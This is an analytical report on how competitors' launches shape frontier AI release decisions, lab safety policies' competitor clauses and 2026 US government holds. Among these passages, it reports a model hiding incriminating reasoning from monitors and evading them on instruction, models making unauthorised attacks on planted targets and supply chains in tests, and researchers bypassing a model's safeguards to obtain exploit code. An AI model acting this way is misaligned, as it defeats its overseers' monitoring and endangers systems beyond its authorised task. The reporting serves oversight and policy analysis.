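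The forecast held up well for one rival, OpenAI. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within 16 days, and OpenAI released Astra just under five months after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which Epoch AI had listed in June among the tests still hard enough to separate the leading models. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it also built a test from 20 newer vulnerabilities, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had therefore probably overtaken Mythos Preview at developing exploits, about two months earlier than expected from the trend alone.

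The prediction about *many* companies is harder to confirm. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open-weight models would match the leading ones at finding bugs in "something like six months". In October, Barry estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That typical lag is very close to Stamos's figure, but Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead when it appeared, so the estimate doesn't establish that any open-weight model had equalled it. For finding bugs alone, Aisle's results suggest that some open models were already useful when Stamos spoke.

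### Astra's delay

On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of new test results, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra. It told the public the next day. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. OpenAI paused some internal work, isolated its testing environments and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. The monitors could trigger a security response to interrupt high-risk activity.

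On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused after the Hugging Face break-in. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless said its new safeguards were good enough to release Astra, and that it would do so "soon".

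Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shortly before OpenAI's statement on the same day, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

#### Did Anthropic shorten the wait?

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 could have moved the launch of Astra by a few days at most. OpenAI's statement of 1 September described weeks of testing and safeguards that it could not have assembled in a few hours. The company had evidently decided to launch before it saw Fable 5.1, unless it had heard about the model in advance. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI did have time to include Fable 5.1 in the comparisons it published with Astra.

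Anthropic might equally have been reacting to OpenAI. It had known since 7 August that Astra was coming, and launching two days before a competitor would have been good marketing. Neither company has published a plan that would show which explanation is right.

OpenAI may have been under a more general competitive pressure, since Fable 5 had been on the market all summer apart from an interruption the US government ordered in June. Altman said that Astra had finished training some time earlier, that his teams had spent the summer on safety, and that OpenAI had slowed later models to allow for that work. 潘's *从“减速”到“加油”！Astra两周抢占13%份额，Anthropic考虑IPO前发布新模型应战* reports that after the launch Altman said the company was trying to get Astra to everyone as soon as possible. These statements are consistent with OpenAI delaying for safety and still wanting the delay to be short, but they don't show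 how long it would have waited without competitors.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards during those weeks. In one set of tests, it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets nearby. With production safeguards off for both models, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra that involves outside tools, which takes considerable computing power.

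Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. The company released Astra anyway because it had found the model less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules in the first place.

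On 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier reassurance. The 27-day delay was evidently too short for outsiders to establish how the model behaves. However, AISI used a new test, so a longer delay might not have exposed the problem unless someone had thought to look for it.

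### How Anthropic responded to Astra

Within about two weeks of its launch, Astra accounted for roughly 13% of business spending on AI, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Fable models, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026). Some investors began to reconsider Anthropic's position as the leading supplier of AI to businesses.

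On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry had to slow how quickly models gain new abilities. A week later Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its stock market listing to counter Astra's momentum. The Straits Times carried the story, which cited three sources, as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). One person said that Anthropic was still assessing the model's safety while discussing whether to release it. The company declined to comment.

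This is the most direct evidence in the sequence that a rival's launch influenced a release decision, because people close to the company named the rival. But the sources described a discussion rather than a decision, and they didn't say that Anthropic had been withholding the model because of risk. It is also unclear which model they meant. Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 5.5 by 6 October and launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at a price about 20% below Astra's, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*. Either model could have been the response to Astra, and Anthropic might have released both on the same dates anyway.

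The plan to launch doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's essay. In an assurance game, a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still launch if it expects the others to carry on. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but that didn't commit them to slowing down, and OpenAI had released its strongest model nine days earlier.

### A release in several parts

By September, both companies were offering their best model at more than one level of restriction, rather than fully releasing or withholding it. Anthropic still split one model into Fable and Mythos, with "different levels of safeguards", according to a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. OpenAI had offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5 since May. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had mainly trained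 its most specialised version to refuse less, and didn't intend it to be much more capable than the public one.

Splitting a model this way makes it easier to keep a dangerous capability restricted. In the earlier game-theory example, an incumbent could withhold everything and earn 60 or release everything and earn 90. If most of the extra 30 comes from programmers and office workers, the company can earn that part while still blocking hacking requests. A rival's launch then puts little pressure on the company to release the restricted capability, as long as the rival restricts it too. Anthropic's behaviour in June fits this well.

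The protection now depends on safeguards working all the time. In April, an outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to get access to it, whereas anyone could open an account and start looking for a way past Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably couldn't prevent every general method of bypassing them, so it aimed to make such methods slow and expensive enough to detect in time. Partly for that reason, it began keeping records of all use of these models for 30 days.

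Restraint can also weaken without any launch. Anthropic could change what a classifier blocks, or admit more organisations to a restricted programme, without changing the model's name. It did some of this in the autumn, when it let all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the adjusted safeguards and lower costs as parts of a single release. On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger programme with three tiers of access for security professionals. These changes may well be sensible, because blocking legitimate security work leaves flaws unrepaired.

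Launch dates don't show changes in which requests a model blocks or who can get the blocks removed, so a rival's influence on those changes is harder to detect. To find out whether competition was eroding restraint on cyber capabilities, a researcher would need dated records of both for each version, and of what each company's competitors allowed at the time.

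## What company safety policies say about a rival's release

Companies rarely publish dated records of what their models block, but most leading developers publish a safety policy that describes when they would hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Some laws now require such documents, but companies write most of the contents themselves and can revise them. Several companies explain in their policies what they may do if a competitor is less careful.

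### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have these safeguards during development.

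The competitor clause applies if another leading developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it can "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and meets all of these conditions:

- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
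- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The words "develop or release" mean that a rival's private model could trigger the clause, although OpenAI would have trouble confirming that one existed.

The clause doesn't name a decision-maker. Under OpenAI's usual procedure, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. No outsider has to agree that a rival's conduct justifies weaker protection.

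A rival's model can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies protect their models. The three conditions don't apply to this review, so OpenAI could accept a set of safeguards partly because a competitor's are worse, without ever describing this as lowering its requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may summarise or redact it.

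A competitor's launch has less effect on how OpenAI classifies a model. For biological and chemical weapons, the High threshold depends on how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that meets this threshold is still classified as High even if every competitor sells something similar.

#### Reactions to the clause

Fortune reported that OpenAI had said it wouldn't release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, said of the new framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also predicted a race to the bottom and said competitive pressure governed the company's decisions more than safety did.

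The third condition limits such a race. If every other developer kept its safeguards stronger than those of the least careful one, none would become equally lax. But one careless company could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than its own. If that company has released an open-weight model whose safeguards users can remove, almost any protection counts as stronger. The limit would then depend on the first condition, and OpenAI hasn't defined what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

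AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar complaint about the policy as a whole. It described the new version as clearer than the old one but objected that OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

#### Whether OpenAI has changed it

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its rules for accepting and reducing risk contain no competitor clause. They say that OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The document didn't replace the earlier Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

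On 18 August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. The rewrite was already under way, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's post discussed monitoring, alignment and security but didn't mention the framework's competitor clause. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new framework by early December, so the April 2025 clause apparently still stands.

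OpenAI doesn't seem to have used a rival's release to justify its own. In September, it justified releasing Astra by the strength of the model's safeguards and did not argue that competitors had already made the same capability available.

### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic's early restraint was informal. In 2023 it said it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. At least one investor understood Anthropic to have said it wouldn't launch a model that meaningfully advanced the frontier, but the company doesn't appear to have published such a promise. Even if it made one privately, it could still have built the most capable model in the world, as long as it didn't release the model. Any such restraint had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised that its largest version beat competitors' models on most common tests.

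The written commitments began with the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Even this version let Anthropic substantially loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

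The October 2024 version made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a competitor clause six months later.

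#### The February 2026 change

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone.

Anthropic presents this as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so one company's pause might achieve little. If careful companies stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise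 to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. By the company's own account, it made the change because of what it expected competitors to do, as in the assurance game, rather than in response to a particular launch.

The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The employee also accepted that readers could easily have believed Anthropic had committed to pausing even if no one else did, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post quoted an earlier article about such commitments, which had described delaying AI "if needed" until protections were ready. The commenter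 thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless other companies aren't delaying".

The defence is accurate because the policy contained the exception, but Anthropic had given the promise far more prominence. Anthropic opened the March 2025 version by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

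#### What Anthropic still promises

The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. An appendix sets out three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could either replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
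| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not cover the situation that worries people most, in which a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, though it clarified in April 2026 that it may still consider a pause, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" one.

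Anthropic must explain itself publicly if it uses competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead. This applies when it concludes that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but proceeds partly because it adds little to that risk. It must then publish how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve this report. If the argument that Anthropic adds little risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve it too.

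None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about hacking, and the change log doesn't record Anthropic removing a hacking threshold since February. Anthropic therefore seems to have withheld Mythos Preview in April even though no threshold required it to. A company can be more cautious than its policy requires, and it can also rewrite a policy that has become inconvenient.

#### Whether a lone pause would help

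PC Gamer described the February change in its headline as Anthropic ditching its "defining safety promise". The employee who led the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments.

Whether Anthropic was right to drop the promise depends mostly on how other companies would have responded to a lone pause. If a pause would have led some of them to slow down, or persuaded a government to act, dropping the promise gave up something valuable. If they would have carried on at the same speed, pausing would have lost Anthropic customers and influence for little benefit. The new policy also no longer requires a pause when competitors are moving ahead, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

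### OpenAI and Anthropic compared with other companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both take rivals into account, but they deal with uncertainty in opposite ways.

| | OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Anthropic, 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What permits weaker restraint | A confirmed rival system without comparable safeguards | Loss of a significant lead, or no strong evidence that all competitors are safe |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk is important |
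| What the company must publish | The change, and evidence that it remains safer than the rival | A comparison with competitors and its role in the decision |
| What protection remains | Safeguards stronger than the rival's | At least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons |

OpenAI's clause doesn't permit it to relax if it can't establish what a competitor has done, whereas Anthropic is free to continue if it can't establish what its competitors are doing, because its first two promises then don't apply. Good information about competitors is scarce, so this difference could matter more than the lists of conditions. It is smaller in practice, though, because OpenAI's ordinary review can consider rivals without meeting the clause's standard of proof.

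Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was less specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. The framework didn't require a confirmed rival release or promise that Google would stay safer than the rival. Google's internal safety and compliance councils decide what to do when a model reaches a threshold in the framework. If the model poses a serious risk that Google hasn't reduced, the company aims to inform the government.

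Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 classified a model as critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that adds nothing to what people can already do with a competitor's model might not meet that definition. Meta would then not need to relax any requirement or announce a change.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used numerical limits in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. For example, its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. A competitor's launch doesn't change that number, but xAI can. All three companies may have revised these policies since.

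#### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It appears to have no equivalent of OpenAI's competitor clause. A provider that signs has to decide whether the risks from its own model are acceptable.

A company can study competitors' models when making safety decisions. OpenAI lists market analyses and lessons from other deployed models among the information it uses. The Code also lets a provider do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference model can belong to another company, but its risks must be acceptable and the provider must know enough about it.

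This leaves some room for interpretation, because providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company could choose criteria that assume dangerous models are already common. But it would have to defend those criteria to a regulator, which none of the company policies requires.

### The marginal-risk argument at its strongest

Suppose a rival's model helps criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year. An incumbent has an equally capable model with equally good safeguards, and releasing it would raise the total to 102. Withholding the model would prevent two attacks, but it would also deprive millions of people of a useful product. If security engineers could use the incumbent's model to prevent five attacks, withholding it would make the public less safe.

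The argument is strongest when the rival has released open weights, as Stability AI did. Even a company that cared only about safety could reach the same conclusion, particularly if it expected to spend the income on safety research.

Anthropic's argument about losing influence goes further, because it could justify a release that adds harm. A company might accept ten extra attacks now if staying at the frontier would let it prevent more later. Outsiders can partly test a model's effect on attacks, but they can hardly check a company's estimate of how much good its influence will do in the future. A company should support each argument with separate evidence and not use the first to avoid defending the second.

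### What a comparable release can add

A small advantage in reliability can make a large difference on a long task, so two models that look similar can still differ a good deal in what they let an attacker do. If a cyberattack has 32 steps that must all succeed, a rival's model that completes each step 95% of the time would complete the whole attack in 19% of attempts (0.95³²), while an incumbent's model that completes each step 98% of the time would do so in 52%. Real attackers can retry failed steps, which would narrow the gap.

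A second release also gives attackers a second set of safeguards to try to bypass. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 80% of attackers and the incumbent's stop 90%. With only the rival's model available, 20% succeed. If attackers can try both, and success against one set of safeguards is unrelated to success against the other, 28% succeed (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Successful misuse rises by 40% even though the incumbent has kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's, as OpenAI's third condition requires. If everyone who can get past the incumbent's safeguards can already get past the rival's, there is no increase. The size of the increase depends on how much the two sets of weaknesses overlap, which companies seldom publish.

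A release can also make a capability available to more people. A start-up with little computing power may be able to serve only a few thousand customers, while a company like Google can put a similar model in products that billions of people use. More computing power also lets each attacker run more attempts.

#### How small increases compound

Each release can pass a reasonable test while the total risk becomes much higher. Suppose five developers release in turn, and each may add up to 20% to the risk that exists at the time. If each adds the full 20%, the final risk is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 times what it was at the start.

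This happens because each release raises the baseline. If all five had to share a single 20% allowance, the total risk could rise only to 1.2 times its original level, but somebody would have to divide the allowance among them.

Some thresholds use a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures biological assistance against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures help with novel weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines determine which models count as dangerous. But when the companies consider how much protection such a model needs, they can take today's competitors into account, so risk can start to compound at that stage. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk. This would make the accumulated risk more visible but would not limit it.

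The factor of 2.5 isn't a forecast. Later releases may add less risk because most people who want to misuse AI already have what they need. If the first release adds 20% and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total rise is 44%. Better defences could also lower the risk between releases. But a company can't tell from its own release alone which of these patterns holds.

### Checking what a rival has done

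Before a company relaxes its safeguards because of a rival's release, it needs to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, and both are hard to establish quickly. In AISI's first comparison, GPT-5.5 looked as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, but the gap reopened within weeks. A developer that had relaxed its safeguards after the first comparison would probably have been wrong, even though the tests were careful and independent.

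Safeguards are harder to assess than capabilities. Outsiders can try to get forbidden answers from a public model, but they can't see how the developer monitors accounts, how quickly it bans people or whom it trusts with fewer restrictions. If the model is private, they may have nothing to test. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether its promises about competitors apply.

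In November 2026, OpenAI began letting independent assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If the assessors publish enough detail, a competitor would have better grounds for comparing its protections with OpenAI's, though it would still need similar evidence from every other company whose conduct it wanted to cite.

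Defenders of competitor clauses can reply that a company under heavy pressure may weaken its safeguards whatever its policy requires, and that a clause at least obliges it to admit this and meet some conditions. A conditional promise might also give competitors more reason to hold back than an unconditional one that nobody believes, if they can see that the company will hold back as long as they do. OpenAI has since argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind, and on 30 November it proposed common safety standards for developers, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

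These are good reasons for a company to write down how it will respond to rivals, provided that outsiders can tell when it has responded to one. OpenAI's clause makes this easier to tell than its ordinary review does, because the clause requires an announcement. In the ordinary review, a competitor's weak safeguards could tip a close decision towards release, and the public might never learn that they had affected it.

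## When governments delay a release

Under their safety policies, OpenAI and Anthropic each decide how a rival's release affects their own. In the summer of 2026, the US government twice intervened in that decision, first ordering Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then asking OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. These interventions come close to a natural experiment, in which an event that researchers didn't arrange changes conditions for some companies but not others.

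| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on AI security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5; OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 8 July | SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launches Grok 4.5 |
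| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |

### The June executive order

The White House's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access.

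Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the order sets no waiting period between that restricted release and a general one. It also doesn't limit internal deployment. The 30 days don't apply if a company keeps a model to itself, as Anthropic has with Model 2, because there is no release to count back from.

The order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created it without existing statutory authority or a new law from Congress.

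Foreign competition had already affected the order before Trump signed it. In May the White House called off a signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, Lawfare reported, and Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, reportedly to warn that voluntary review could become licensing. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final version cut this to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Governments may loosen their rules when they fear foreign competitors, much as companies do with domestic rivals.

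### Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

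The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

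Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. This is the same marginal-risk argument used to justify launches, but here Anthropic used it to contest a government order. If its tests were right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. The government could still reasonably have worried that, with more work, a method that had got past the safeguards once would unlock abilities that other models lacked.

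Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably relied on export rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can apply these rules by letter, with immediate effect. It had never used them to control access to an AI model, and it is unclear whether they cover remote use, because customers never receive the model's weights. The rules apply more clearly to foreign employees who handle the weights, and Anthropic might have needed some of those employees to fix the safeguards.

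On 26 June, the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models, and the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. A week after Fable 5's return, Mythos 5 was still available only to some US organisations (Reuters, *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*, 2026).

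Fable 5 came back with stricter safeguards. A new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. It is hard to say how much safer this made the public, because Anthropic reported that the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

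### OpenAI's 13-day delay

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios's source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) supports the comparison, reporting that the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI said the model fell short of the company's "Critical" threshold.

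On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

This delay is easier to measure than most because Altman disclosed the original plan. He wrote that day that OpenAI was launching a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The general release came on 9 July, so the request delayed it by 13 days. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch anyway, so the delay caused by the request could be slightly shorter.

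A White House official later denied that the government had approved the release and said "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This seems formally correct, since OpenAI had received a request, not an order. But two weeks earlier OpenAI had seen the government force Anthropic's best models off the market, so refusing would have been a considerable risk.

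The episode is also a rough test of how much OpenAI's timing depended on its main rival. If Fable 5's launch had been pushing OpenAI to release GPT-5.6, OpenAI should have felt less pressure once Fable 5 was withdrawn. By 26 June, Fable 5 had been unavailable for two weeks, and OpenAI still planned to launch to everyone. This suggests that OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 whether or not Fable 5 was on sale. The test is weak, though, because OpenAI could expect Fable 5 to return soon, and a competitor's absence is a good time to win its customers.

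### Rivals and customers during the holds

Grok 4.5 was a direct commercial rival to both companies' models. Musk called it comparable to Anthropic's Opus models, and SpaceXAI charged $2 per million input tokens (the small units of text that models process), compared with $5 for Opus 4.8. SpaceXAI didn't claim to match its competitors' latest and largest models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

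There is no public sign that the government asked SpaceXAI to delay Grok 4.5. The model may have been too weak to need a review. It solved 64.7% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 80.4% for Fable 5, according to Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*. But these were the company's own figures, they measured programming rather than hacking, and SpaceXAI published no model card, so outsiders can't tell whether the government applied the same standard to all three companies.

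GPT-5.6's general release came a day after Grok 4.5's, but OpenAI had announced the date late on 7 July, before Grok 4.5 launched, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI was responding. Grok 4.5 had been in private testing since late June, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*, so it was probably already close to release. Musk may have chosen the day to launch before OpenAI, but nobody has produced evidence that he did.

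Information about customers is scarce. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reasoned that a frozen flagship model sends paying customers elsewhere, but gave no figures. Use of Chinese open models on OpenRouter rose sharply around this time, and Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* linked the increase to customers' efforts to cut costs. Grok's app doesn't seem to have benefited from Fable 5's absence, since its market share fell from 10.6% in May to 8.7% in June. However, programmers who had been using Fable 5 were unlikely to replace it with a consumer app.

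Anthropic's losses may well have been small. Its other models stayed on sale, so customers could go back to Opus 4.8, and few could have built much on Fable 5 in three days. Researchers also have only those three days of normal usage to compare with later figures.

The holds also overlapped for five days, from 26 June to 1 July, when neither company's newest model was generally available. For the next eight days, only OpenAI was waiting. A change in the market during those weeks could reflect either hold, or something unrelated such as Grok's low price. The government also chose which companies to restrict partly by what their models could do, so SpaceXAI is a poor control group. The two holds are good evidence that a government can stop a release within hours and that OpenAI's launch moved by about two weeks, but they are little help in judging whether a hold on every developer would relieve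 competitive pressure, because no such hold took place.

### Delays in Europe

Europe has many more cases, though of a different kind. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study published by GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's availability in Europe and the US, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

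Companies delayed or never made 11% of these releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). The study's total of 68 cases therefore seems to count a model twice if it was affected in both places. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, especially data protection law and its effect on training with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any delay, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period and weren't yet enforceable.

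These attributions depend heavily on what companies chose to make public. A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for the delay of a product that isn't ready.

Only one delay involved the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index at the time. Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after the US, although European developers could use the model through its API from the start. The UK never had to wait for a top-ranked model.

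The same law also affected companies differently. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than twice the overall rate. The effect of a general rule depends on how each company builds its products and how much legal risk it accepts.

Opponents of US vetting have cited Europe as a warning. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argued that heavy regulation there had delayed products and left consumers behind. The study partly supports this, but it also found that delays generally became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or UK. The US order then removed Fable 5 everywhere, including Europe. The researchers suggest that American security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers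 called Washington's power a "kill switch".

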